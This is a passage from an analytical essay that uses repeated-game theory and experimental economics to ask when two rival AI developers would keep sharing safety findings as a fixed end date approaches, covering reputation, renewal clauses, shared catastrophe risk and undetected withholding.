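Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this kind of noise eventually destroys a reputation. In their model, a long-lived player meets a succession of opponents, who each play once and see noisy public signals of that player's past actions. The long-lived player may be committed to a certain action or may be an ordinary player imitating one who is. The opponents almost surely learn eventually that an ordinary player is ordinary, unless the imitated action is part of an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, sharing isn't part of any such equilibrium.

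To see why, suppose A were convinced that even a self-interested B shared everything it found. A would take silence to mean that B had found nothing, so B could withhold findings without damaging its reputation, and would do so. So A has to expect some withholding, and each silent quarter counts a little against B. Once A has a settled opinion of B, a single silent quarter barely changes it, and B risks almost nothing by withholding one more finding. But the silent quarters add up over the years, and A eventually learns that B is self-interested.

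*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extended the result to two long-lived players, which is closer to the case of two developers. Reputations also disappear under private monitoring, and in finitely repeated games that are long enough, though the proof does not give a figure for the required length.

Two years may be too short for this to happen. Suppose a reciprocating B would have a finding to share in 80 percent of quarters. A self-interested B finds just as much but withholds one finding in ten, so it shares in 72 percent of quarters. A initially puts the chance that B is reciprocating at 1/3. If B then shares in six of the eight quarters, A's estimate should fall only to 32 percent. After a hundred quarters, with nothing shared in 28 of them, it should be about 7 percent.

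Cripps and colleagues call the benefit of a reputation a "short-run" effect, and they show in a later paper that it can be powerful even under private monitoring. This supports the view that a reputation can last for eight quarters. However, their result on the size of the benefit assumes a very patient player in a game that never ends, so it doesn't guarantee that the benefit would be large for A and B.

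The slow loss of reputation also has a drawback for A. If two silent quarters hardly affect A's opinion of B, fear of exposure will do little to stop B from withholding one finding in ten. B would presumably withhold the finding it least wanted to share, which could easily be the one A most needed. The exchange might then look healthy until quarter 7 even though it never included the most sensitive findings.

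### What developers would do

If withholding is visible and p is above 1/3, the reputation model predicts that both developers share normally through quarter 6. When only A has doubts about its rival, B stops sharing in quarter 7 and A stops in quarter 8, so they withhold three of their sixteen findings.

Sharing can last a quarter longer if each developer is unsure whether the other is reciprocating. Suppose each assigns probability p to the other reciprocating, and expects even a self-interested rival to share in quarter 7. A then expects 2 + 3p over the last two quarters if it shares in quarter 7, and 3 if it withholds, so sharing is again at least as good when p is 1/3 or more. Both can then share through quarter 7, leaving only the two findings of quarter 8 unshared.

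With less trust, sharing starts to break down earlier. If p is 1/5, a self-interested B might stop sharing in quarter 5, and once A saw this, it would have no reason to share again. Across many exchanges, average sharing would then decline over the second year instead of dropping suddenly at the end.

The timing of the drop in sharing should also depend on the end date. If A and B agreed in quarter 4 to extend their exchange to quarter 12, a drop they had expected in quarter 7 or 8 should move to quarter 11 or 12. A developer that openly withheld safety information in quarter 3 should lose its rival's cooperation immediately, however far off the end was.

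## The view that the date is seldom a real end

A and B will probably both still be in business in quarter 9. If something they care about then depends on what they did in quarter 8, a self-interested developer has a reason not to withhold even in that last quarter. Under both the pessimistic view and the milder one, it would withhold.

### Rewards and punishments at a review

Suppose a regulator reviews its rules just after quarter 8, and each developer must back or contest a common safety standard. Both do well if they back it together, and badly if one backs it and the other contests it.

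| | B backs the standard | B contests it |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the standard** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A contests it** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Unlike the stage game, the review has more than one equilibrium. A and B should each back the standard if they expect the other to back it, and contest it if they expect the other to contest it. They can therefore choose between these outcomes based on their past behavior.

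Suppose both developers plan to share every quarter and then back the standard, but if either ever withholds, both will withhold from then on and contest the standard. In quarter 8, a developer that shares gets 2 and then 4 at the review, while one that withholds gets 3 and then 1. Withholding would gain it 1 that quarter but lose it 3 at the review, so it shares. If it withheld in quarter 7, it would also lose the 2 from quarter 8, and the loss grows the earlier it withholds. Backward induction now supports sharing in every quarter.

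Even an uncertain review can offset the gain from withholding. If there were only a one-in-three chance that the regulator would take up the standard, the expected loss would be 1, equal to that gain.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games with a known end in which players see each other's moves. Under weak conditions, for any payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each at least its minimax payoff, a long enough game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs come close to them. The main condition is that every player does better in one equilibrium of the stage game than in another. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition because it has only one equilibrium, but adding the review provides the needed choice of equilibria.

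Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that a weaker condition is enough. One player with something at stake at the end can be used to influence the others. Suppose B gets 2 at the review whether they both back the standard or both contest it, while A still gets 4 or 1. In quarter 8, B has nothing to lose and withholds. A shares anyway to protect its 4, which gives B a payoff of 3. But A will do this only if B shared in quarter 7, so B shares then. The two developers lose one finding out of sixteen, even though the review itself gives B no reason to share.

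### How large the threat has to be

The loss at the review has to exceed the 1 that a developer gains by withholding once, but it doesn't have to grow with the length of the exchange. In their later synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game" of unspecified form, and show that cooperation depends on how severe a threat the end-game contains. A modest threat can support a long exchange because each quarter of sharing it secures adds another 2 to what a developer could lose by withholding in the quarter before.

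If developers can share part of a finding, an even smaller threat is enough to keep them sharing. Suppose that the loss from sharing and the benefit from receiving are both proportional to how much is shared, and that a developer that commits a breach loses only 0.1 at the review. In quarter 8, each can be trusted to share a tenth of a finding, since withholding that much gains 0.1. This leaves each of them 0.2 better off, so a developer that commits a breach in quarter 7 would lose 0.3, and they can share three tenths. In quarter 6 they can share nine tenths, and in quarters 1 to 5 everything. Benoît and Krishna similarly show that firms in a standard oligopoly model could keep up a cartel for most of a long but finite life if they had a penny to divide at the end.

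Real findings may be hard to divide this way. Half the description of a software flaw could be useless to the recipient, or it could reveal nearly the whole flaw.

More frequent exchanges also help. If A and B share material every week, a developer that withholds one week's worth gains about 0.08 instead of 1, so a proportionally smaller threat can deter it. This works only if the rival notices within the week.

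### When both would rather forgive

The threat to contest the standard is weak because A would also lose 3 by punishing B for withholding in quarter 8. The two could instead meet before the review, agree that the matter is closed and back the standard. If B foresees this, it has no reason to share in quarter 8, and the reason to share in each earlier quarter then disappears too.

In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1993) studied which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate like this. As the game gets longer, the set of surviving payoffs approaches either a single point or a connected set of efficient outcomes, where no player can gain without another losing.

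Developers can avoid this weakness by choosing a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose that at the review they could also adopt a standard drafted by A, which would give A 5 and B 2, or one drafted by B, which would give B 5 and A 2. Each of these is an equilibrium, like the compromise that gives both 4. If B withholds in quarter 8, they adopt A's draft. B gains 1 by withholding but loses 2 at the review, while A gets 5 instead of 4 and so has no reason to forgive B.

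A deposit would work in a similar way. In one example from Benoît and Krishna's synthesis, two players each put money into a fund at the start and divide it at the end, and they get nothing if they disagree about the division. A and B could each deposit a little more than 1. They would expect to split the fund equally if both had shared throughout, and otherwise expect all of it to go to the one that kept sharing.

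Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested a game much like the review example with students at an American university. In the first period, two players each set a low, medium or high price, and the only equilibrium was for both to choose low. In the second, they could settle on any of three equilibria, which paid each player 30, 90 or 120. In theory, players could sustain high prices in the first period only by threatening to settle on the equilibrium that paid 30 in the second.

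Without any communication, cooperation nearly disappeared. After ten rounds, each against a new partner, only 4 percent of players chose the high price in the first period. When the players could then chat freely before each game, most chose the high price at first. Cooperation fell for several rounds but recovered, and 72 percent chose the high price in round 20. Messages threatening a punishment severe enough to make cheating unprofitable helped most. Players who could only pick their threats from a menu usually chose ones that were too mild, and by round 20 just 12 percent of them chose the high price.

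Other players could chat again between the two periods. They cooperated more than any other group, and their cooperation never declined, although in theory this chance to forgive should have destroyed it. They did try to avoid punishing each other financially, but players whose partner had cheated used the chat to scold the cheater, which seems to have worked as a punishment.

*Credible communication and cooperation* reports the opposite effect in another two-stage experiment, where talking before the game helped significantly less when players could also talk between the stages. So renegotiation can undermine cooperation, though it doesn't always. Companies may also care less than students about being scolded by a rival, unless it happens in public.

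Leaving aside the temptation to forgive, there is some direct evidence that a second equilibrium matters. *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?* (2013) compared ordinary finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas with versions that had an extra equilibrium. Cooperation rose when a player would lose by being the only one to depart from the extra equilibrium, as in the review example, but not when the player would lose nothing.

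A and B would also have trouble following the students' example. Competition authorities look for explicit threats of punishment as evidence in cartel cases, so A and B's lawyers might stop them from putting one in writing, even to protect a safety exchange.

### An agreement that the parties may renew

Suppose a sunset clause limits the exchange to terms of eight quarters, and each term has a probability q of being renewed with the same payoffs. Before the next term starts, each developer sees whether the other shared in quarter 8. Once either developer withholds information, neither shares again, even if the agreement continues. Neither developer discounts future payoffs.

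Let V be what a developer expects, at the start of a term, if both always share. It gets 16 from this term and has a chance q of starting another:

V = 16 + qV, so V = 16/(1 − q).

In quarter 8, sharing brings 2 + qV and withholding brings 3. Sharing is at least as good when

qV ≥ 1, or 16q ≥ 1 − q, or q ≥ 1/17.

A renewal chance of about 6 percent is therefore enough to keep a developer sharing in the final quarter. Sharing is easier to sustain in earlier quarters, because a developer that withholds information in one of them also loses the rest of the current term.

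The required chance is so low because a renewal brings eight more quarters. For terms of n quarters, the threshold is 1/(2n + 1), so q must be at least 1/9 with one-year terms and at least 1/3 with single-quarter terms. The threshold is also 1/3 for an exchange with no known end.

If a developer gives each quarter only 90 percent of the weight of the one before, the threshold rises from 6 to about 9 percent, which is still low. An unusually damaging finding is a bigger problem. Even with a 50 percent chance of renewal, the next terms are worth only 16 to a developer in quarter 8, so it would withhold any finding if sharing it would hurt it by more than that. If a rival might never discover the breach, the threshold also depends on the chance of detection.

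The formula also assumes that another renewal is always possible. If the law allows only one renewal, developers know that quarter 16 is the latest possible end. They then have no reason to share in that quarter and, reasoning backward, none in any earlier quarter, whatever q is. A renewal chance that shrinks toward zero has the same effect when developers can only share or withhold.

An early announcement that an agreement will lapse could end the sharing before the agreement ends. Suppose A and B learn at the end of quarter 6 whether the agreement will continue. The threshold is still 1/17, because a developer that withholds in quarter 6 puts the same expected amount at risk. But if they learn that it won't continue, quarter 8 becomes a real end, and they withhold the four findings of quarters 7 and 8.

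Members of a larger exchange could stagger their end dates. Benoît and Krishna describe a game in which every player eventually leaves but newcomers keep arriving. Players who have always cooperated receive especially good treatment just before they leave. In a safety exchange, the other members might keep sharing with a departing developer in its last quarter, even though it withholds information. It would then get 3, but only if it had shared in every earlier quarter. The others would accept this because they expect the same treatment when they leave.

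### Dates that only one developer knows

A sunset clause is public, but a developer's decision to leave an exchange may not be. If developer A plans to leave after quarter 8 and developer B doesn't know it, A still has a reason to share in quarter 7, because B will then share in quarter 8.

In *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, Renault (1997) showed that cooperation can survive even when each player knows an upper limit on the length of the game. For this to happen, each player must think the other might be overestimating the length, and the players must be patient and have enough rounds left.

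An experiment shows how this can happen. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, and neither knew which they had. A player who saw 20 knew that the game would last 20 or 25 rounds. If it lasted 25, the partner had seen 25 and thought it might last 30. A partner who had seen 30 would have allowed for 35, and so on. Both players knew that the game would end, but they had no commonly known limit from which to reason backward. Cooperation until the second-to-last round was therefore an equilibrium, and many players did cooperate.

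Cooperation can be possible even when players have very little doubt about when the game ends. *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known* (Neyman 1999) considers players who almost always know the exact number of rounds and are never wrong by more than a fixed number. Each may also know that the other knows, and know that the other knows that, through many layers. Cooperation is still possible if this chain of knowledge ends at some point. However, theorems like this concern long games, and eight quarters may be too few for them to apply.

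The model in Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) fits A and B more closely. Each player knows its own exit date but not the other's, and the game ends when the first one leaves. With the developers' payoffs and independent exit dates, A and B can share until one of them reaches its last quarter if there is at least a 1/3 chance each quarter that both will stay for the next. The threshold is the same when neither knows any date. Knowing their own dates only stops the leaver from sharing its final finding, or both developers from sharing theirs if they leave together.

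Private knowledge does more harm when A and B probably have the same date in mind, for example because both plan to leave when a certain law expires. In quarter 7, A then suspects that B will withhold information in quarter 8 anyway. Salmi calculates the highest probability of a shared date at which the simple plan of sharing until one's last quarter still works. For A and B, it is 1/2.

Above that level, developers can still share for a time, but each has to start withholding with some probability before its last quarter. A rival that keeps sharing then seems more likely to be staying, much as it seemed more likely to be a reciprocating developer in the reputation model. Salmi proves that this lets players cooperate for nearly all of a sufficiently long game, as long as a shared date is not certain.

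Over eight quarters, the loss can be large. In one version of Salmi's model, the exchange has a single end date, and each developer independently has some chance of knowing it. Suppose that chance is 90 percent, and a developer that doesn't know the date expects a long exchange. Solving Salmi's conditions for A and B shows that both are certain to share through quarter 3. If A keeps sharing after that, the chance that B also shares is 90 percent in quarter 4, but it falls to 33 percent in quarter 5 and 10 percent in quarter 8. That is much better than no sharing, but most of the second year's sharing is lost.

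Telling each developer separately about an end date is better for sharing than announcing it to both, and Salmi suggests that organizations facing a breakup might do this with their staff. But if neither developer would otherwise have known the date, telling them, even privately, usually does no good and may do harm. Salmi also expects cooperation to suffer if players learn each other's exit dates over time, which could easily happen with two companies that have overlapping staff and customers.

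### Dealings outside the exchange

A and B may also meet as cloud supplier and customer, as members of a standards body or as competitors for the same engineers. Benoît and Krishna's synthesis allows for this by adding a payoff after the last round that depends on everything the players did before. Their examples include bonuses, pensions and a player's discomfort at having cheated. A and B would still share in quarter 8 if a breach reduced this payoff by more than 1.

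A punishment that a company would carry out is harder to find. Suppose B rents computing capacity from A, and A threatens not to renew the contract if B withholds a finding. If A has no other customer for the capacity, refusing to renew would lose it money, so B may not believe the threat. If other customers are waiting, the threat is credible, but it works only if A would still prefer to renew when B shares. Otherwise B would lose the contract either way.

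Hiring has the second problem. A would presumably recruit B's best engineers whenever it could, so threatening to do so after a breach gives B no extra reason to share. A could make the threat meaningful by agreeing not to recruit them while B shares, but an agreement between rivals not to hire each other's staff could be illegal.

A standards body looks more promising, because its members often need one another's support and can reasonably give or refuse it. Like the review example, it works less well if both companies want the standard badly enough to forgive a breach.

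### Whether this assumes the problem away

One could object that this view avoids the original question by adding a review, a new term or a cloud contract after the end date. The backward-induction proof naturally fails if the game continues.

Supporters of this view can agree that the proof is correct. They dispute whether a given date satisfies its premise that nothing afterwards depends on what A and B did before. That is a question of fact, and a date can satisfy the premise. For example, if A were selling its AI business and leaving the field after quarter 8, no review or renewal would deter it.

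Benoît and Krishna's argument works with a strictly finite future. They criticize treating a finite game as if it lasted forever, calling it "rather curious" to assume that rational players see twenty rounds as an infinite number. In the review example, A and B make one more choice after quarter 8 and then never meet again. Contesting the standard is a credible punishment because each does better by contesting it when the other does, even without any later reward. Only the renewal argument needs a future with no known limit.

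A stronger objection is that a later meeting makes sharing possible without making it likely. It is also an equilibrium for A and B to withhold in all eight quarters and then back the standard anyway. The review protects sharing only if both expect its outcome to depend on what each of them shared. The students in Cooper and Kühn's experiment rarely managed this until they could talk freely, even though the game linked the two periods and they had played it ten times.

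If two developers expect such a link, their sharing should continue through quarter 8 without dropping. The reputation model predicts a drop in quarter 7 or 8 even when all goes well. A drop just before the end date would therefore suggest that the developers regarded it as a real end, whatever the agreement said about renewal.

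## The view that sharing pays even in the last round

On this view, the table leaves out a benefit of sharing. It shows a developer losing 1 when it shares in quarter 8, but if a serious accident at B would also hurt A, A protects itself by helping B avoid one. When that protection is worth more than the 1 it loses by sharing, A shares in quarter 8 even if it doesn't expect to deal with B again.

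### The condition for sharing in quarter 8

Let L be what A would lose if a serious accident happened at B, and let D be the amount by which A's finding lowers the probability of one. Sharing costs A 1 and saves it D × L on average, so A shares without any future reward when

D × L > 1.

If L is 200, D has to be more than 1/200, or half a percentage point. If each finding lowers the probability by a full point, D × L is 2, and a developer's payoff rises by 2 whenever it shares. The recipient's gain of 3 already includes the lower risk to itself.

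| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A's payoff is now 1 higher if it shares, whatever B does. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and backward induction leads to sharing in every quarter. A doesn't need to trust B, watch it or threaten it. It would even send its finding to a rival that had withheld for seven quarters. If this view is right, we should expect companies to keep sharing serious findings after the end date, even with companies that share nothing in return.

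Even a smaller benefit makes sharing easier to sustain. If D is a quarter of a point, D × L is 0.5, and a developer gains only 0.5 by withholding instead of 1. The chance of renewal needed to keep it sharing in quarter 8 then falls from 1/17 to 1/41. In the reputation model, with two quarters left, A needs only a 1/6 chance that its rival is a reciprocator, down from 1/3.

The threshold also rises with the cost of sharing. In a release window, when the cost might be 2, a finding has to lower the probability by one percentage point.

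### What an accident elsewhere costs

An L of 200 is more than twelve times the 16 that A gets from two years of mutual sharing in the original table. A loss that large from an accident at another company is plausible only if the accident turned customers or governments against the whole industry, or did physical damage so widespread that no company could escape it.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which tells plant owners about problems found at other plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. Rees's history of this change is titled *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes the companies' position well.

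*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI. It lists "shared downside", a large loss for everyone when nobody cooperates, among five factors that make cooperation more likely. It also compares INPO with Responsible Care, a less successful program in the chemical industry, and suggests that INPO may have done better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. So the nuclear case doesn't show that shared danger alone is enough for cooperation.

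A rival's ordinary accidents may even help A. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. Each firm's profit rises with its competitors' costs, which include the cost of accidents such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Suppose two firms sell fairly similar products (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and each has costs equal to half the highest price any customer would pay. By Tsoy's formula, a 10 percent rise in one firm's costs then raises the other's profit by about 14 percent. The model covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

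The threshold for sharing is higher when a finding would prevent both ordinary and serious accidents, because A gives up what it would have gained from B's ordinary accidents. Suppose A's finding would lower the chance of an ordinary accident at B by 5 percentage points, and A would have gained 10 from that accident. A then loses an extra 0.5 on average by sharing, so the finding has to lower the chance of a serious accident by 0.75 percentage points instead of 0.5.

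### Which findings pass

D can't be larger than B's original risk. If B has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, A's finding has to remove a quarter of that risk to reach the threshold of half a percentage point. If the chance is 0.4 percent, even a finding that removed the risk completely would fall short. But a finding may protect several companies at once. In a group of six, a finding that lowers the risk at each of the other five by 0.1 points reaches the threshold, provided that A loses no more by telling five rivals than by telling one.

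The case for sharing in the last round is probably strongest for information about threat actors, because the sharer loses so little by passing it on. If the loss is 0.05, D needs to be only 0.025 points. Developers also lose little by reporting most jailbreaks, but attackers have many others to choose from, and the damage usually stays with the developer whose model gave the answer. The case is stronger for a jailbreak that drew out instructions for a biological weapon.

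Sharing an internal incident has greater downsides, and its value depends on whether other developers have the same fault. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to find three cases of its own, which suggests that D can be large when the fault comes from a common practice, such as how developers isolate their tests. Sharing a lapse peculiar to one company would not be worthwhile in the last round.

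Sharing evidence of a dangerous capability may prevent the worst accidents, but it also gives up the most lead time. If sharing it lowers the developer's payoff by 4, D has to be 2 points for sharing to be worthwhile. A developer can reduce this loss by giving the warning without the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they found in cryptography. Protective methods vary the most in whether they are worth sharing. A method that stops a model from escaping its test environment could be worth sharing, but one that mainly makes a product more reliable helps sell it, so the developer has a strong reason to keep that method private.

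These judgments are rough, since even the developers would struggle to put numbers on D and L. But they suggest that the condition holds for a minority of findings, and that the sharing it supports depends on how dangerous developers believe their technology is.

### Restraint against a common disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when fear of a shared disaster can restrain two profit-seeking firms. The model covers how fast firms develop AI, not whether they share findings, and has no end date. It therefore supports the idea behind the last-round condition but does not test that condition.

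Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves by staying at the threshold.

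What they do depends on the disaster risk, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate. There are three regions:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a tied start at the threshold isn't. By racing together instead of pacing together, the firms add (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits, which outweighs the danger.
- If the risk is between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would both be better off pacing, but one that slows down alone may only lose its lead.
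- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. A firm in the lead at the threshold would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Even above 1, whether the leader shows restraint depends on the starting point. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

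The highest-risk region most resembles the case where D × L exceeds 1, because some restraint is worthwhile there whatever the rival does. In the middle region, the firms are more like A and B before the regulatory review, when each cooperates only if it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag before a firm's internal capabilities become visible and start to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length, and keeps that lead even if the rival races too once it finds out. In the middle region, if the risk also has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing can therefore survive only when the lag is short enough. Pacing fails at low risk whatever the lag, and can survive any lag when risk is above the upper boundary.

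Firms can tolerate longer delays when the danger is greater. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 (as in one of the paper's examples) and a constant risk above the threshold, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Delay could also be a problem for a safety exchange if a developer used what it learned to move ahead before its rivals noticed.

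### Rivals who need each other's next idea

Rivals may also share when they face no common danger, because each needs the other's next idea. In an economic model of conversations between competitors, two firms take turns having ideas that lower their costs. A firm can have the next idea only if it has heard the last one. A firm that keeps an idea to itself gains an advantage with the customers they both serve, but the conversation stops and it never hears the improvement its rival might have made.

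When each new idea is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the firms keep talking if

chance of a next idea × that fraction ≥ share of customers in common.

If the chance is 50 percent and each idea is worth 95 percent as much as the last, the firms can share as long as they compete for no more than 47.5 percent of their customers. If ideas didn't build on one another, the firms would never share honestly, even with no known end date, because in this model a firm doesn't discover that its rival has lied until the conversation is over.

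Protective methods fit this pattern fairly well. Developer A might publish a defense, developer B might find a way around it, and A would then need to hear about B's attack. Reports of internal incidents fit less well, because B's next incident doesn't depend on whether B heard about A's.

But in the model, ideas that build on each other give a firm a reason to share only while it might still get a reply, so A has no such reason in quarter 8. The model's firms never know which idea will be the last, because they talk until one of them has no new idea. Adding a known last exchange makes sharing unravel from the end, because the firm with the last idea can get nothing in return for it and does better with their shared customers by keeping it.

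In the model, a firm that starts a second conversation has to give the newcomer everything it learned in the first. It will start one only if the first conversation produced few ideas, so the most valuable knowledge tends to stay with the fewest firms.

### Cooperation that makes withholding less attractive

The payoffs may also change during the exchange. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, suppose that players begin by caring only about their own payoffs but give more and more weight to the group's average payoff as they cooperate. If anyone defects, they all become selfish again.

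Suppose A and B have both shared through quarter 7. Let w be the weight A still gives to its own payoff, with the rest going to the pair's average payoff. If both share in quarter 8, A's payoff and the average are both 2. If A withholds, it gets 3 but the average falls to 1, so A values the result at 3w + (1 − w), or 1 + 2w. A shares if w is at most 1/2. For w to fall from 1 to 1/2 over seven quarters, each quarter of sharing has to reduce it by at least 9.4 percent.

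Cooperation can be weakest in the middle of the exchange, when the players have less to lose than at the start and care less about each other than they will at the end. But Milchtaich and Weiss prove that if altruism grows steadily and the length of the exchange is fixed, players who are willing to cooperate in the first and last rounds are also willing to cooperate in the rounds between.

In a second version, the players don't change but slowly learn whether they gain by defecting, and cooperation can fail in the middle rounds. In one example of up to 40 rounds, players would gain by defecting only in round 15, and only slightly, but this prevents cooperation in all the earlier rounds.

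Milchtaich and Weiss cite a laboratory labor market as evidence that loyalty grows over time. Workers had no financial reason to make an effort in the 15th and last round, but they still worked harder the longer they had been with the same employer. Safety researchers at two companies might develop similar loyalty to each other, but they may not make the final decision about what their employers disclose.

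A history of sharing could also make the next finding cheaper for the company to share, because lawyers have already approved a procedure and engineers have already set up a secure channel. If the cost started at 1 and fell by 10 percent a quarter, it would be 0.48 by quarter 8. With L at 200, a finding would then be worth sharing if it reduced the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Leaving it to someone else

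Even when an accident would hurt every developer, each one counts only its own loss. Suppose six companies would each lose 200 in an accident, and a company loses 1 by sharing a finding. Sharing is worthwhile for the group if it lowers the risk of an accident by at least 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. The company with the finding will share it for its own protection only if doing so lowers the risk by at least 0.5 percentage points.

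*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how large the gap between private and joint interests can be. In its main scenario, a catastrophe at any of three laboratories destroys what all three have at stake. They still race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, partly because each wants to be first, even though taking 69 months would be best for them jointly. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at the 18-month pace, so the figures are illustrative.

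The problem is different when several developers know the same thing. Suppose A and B have both found a flaw, and either could warn a third developer, C. Whoever sends the warning loses 1, but A and B each gain 2 if C is warned, so each would send it if the other didn't. If neither knows what the other will do, then in one equilibrium each warns C half the time, and C hears nothing a quarter of the time. With five informed developers, the chance that nobody warns C rises to 42 percent.

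This second problem is easily solved by making one developer or an outside body responsible for passing on each warning. For findings between 0.08 and 0.5 points, the developers still need a reputation to protect, a review or a chance of renewal. These incentives can be weaker than they would need to be without the shared danger, which reduces what developers gain by withholding.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

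L counts only A's own losses. Askell and colleagues point out that much of the harm from AI may fall on people who are neither customers nor owners of the company responsible, and that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what it could ever pay. If an accident did enormous damage but A lost only 20, A's finding would have to lower the accident's probability by 5 percentage points for sharing to be worthwhile to A.

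Liability law, the obvious remedy, mostly changes B's incentives rather than A's. If B must pay for its own accidents, it has more reason to ask for A's findings and act on them, but A has no more reason to offer them unless it could be liable for failing to warn. L rises for A when one company's accident has consequences for every developer, such as a ban on a whole class of models. Companies may also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case and think other motives usually favor responsible development.

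### Findings that speed up a rival

The condition also assumes that B becomes safer but otherwise behaves as before. B may instead use the finding to move faster, as the rival in Ding's model does after a warning. A then loses more of its lead, and some of the danger can return. If a finding removes one point of risk but B's extra speed adds back 0.6, the net reduction is only 0.4 points, and A should withhold the finding.

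Even progress on safety alone can have this effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept to the same speed. But they race faster because the danger is smaller, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements tested, the faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. If the same held for a single finding, the threshold for A would rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 points.

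Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, in which faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, though firms may still race. One difference is that their firms watch each other and adjust their speed as they go, while each laboratory in the other model chooses a research share once and keeps to it. A could therefore share a finding with less worry if it could see what B did with it.

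## The view that hidden withholding matters more than the date

On this view, undetected withholding threatens a safety exchange more than an end date does. Companies usually can't tell whether another company has withheld a finding or found nothing. A review, concern for its reputation or the prospect of renewal gives a company a reason to share only if the others can tell the difference.

Withholding is easier to detect for some findings than for others. Attackers often use the same methods against several companies, so A has some idea of what B must have seen. Many people look for jailbreaks, so one that B kept quiet about will probably turn up elsewhere, though A couldn't easily prove that B had known of it. An internal incident may leave evidence only in B's own records, so A might never hear of it, or might learn of it years later from a former employee or a lawsuit.

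### What a low chance of detection does to renewal

The *detection chance*, d, is the probability that an act of withholding is discovered. Suppose first that both developers learn of a breach immediately or never, and that there are no false alarms. The exchange again runs in eight-quarter terms with a renewal chance of q, and a known breach ends all sharing. At the start of a term, a developer still expects V = 16/(1 − q) if both always share.

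In quarter 8, a developer that shares expects 2 + qV. One that withholds gets 3 and keeps its prospects only if nobody finds out, so it expects 3 + (1 − d)qV. Sharing is at least as good when

dqV ≥ 1, or 16dq ≥ 1 − q, or q ≥ 1/(1 + 16d).

If every breach comes to light, the exchange needs a 6 percent chance of renewal, as in the original renewal example. The required chance rises to 38 percent if one breach in ten comes to light, and to 76 percent if one in fifty does. If sharing an unusually damaging finding would cost 4 instead of 1, and d is 0.02, the developer will withhold it unless the chance of renewal is at least 93 percent.

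When q is too low, the developers lose findings from earlier quarters as well as from quarter 8. Suppose q is 50 percent and d is 4 percent. A developer that withholds in quarter 8 then gains 1 and loses 0.64 on average, so neither developer shares. Each future term is now worth only seven quarters of sharing, which lowers the average loss from withholding in quarter 7 to 0.56, so sharing stops there too. The same reasoning ends sharing in every earlier quarter, even though the exchange has an even chance of renewal and no known last term.

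Removing the end date wouldn't solve this. In an exchange with no terms at all, let w again be the weight on the next quarter. Withholding gains 1 now and, with probability d, forfeits 2 in every later quarter, so sharing requires

w ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

For a patient developer, the exchange has to last a quarter and a half on average under perfect detection. That rises to six quarters when d, the probability of detection, is 0.1, and to twenty-six when d is 0.02.

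### What it does to the other reasons to share

A developer gains 1 by withholding information and loses 3 if it is caught at the regulatory review, so the penalty deters it only if the chance of being caught, d, is at least 1/3. If the punishment is to adopt the victim's draft of the standard, the loss is 2 and d must be at least 1/2. A deposit must also be larger when detection is less likely. If one breach in ten is detected, a developer must stand to lose 10, whereas a little more than 1 would be enough if every breach were detected.

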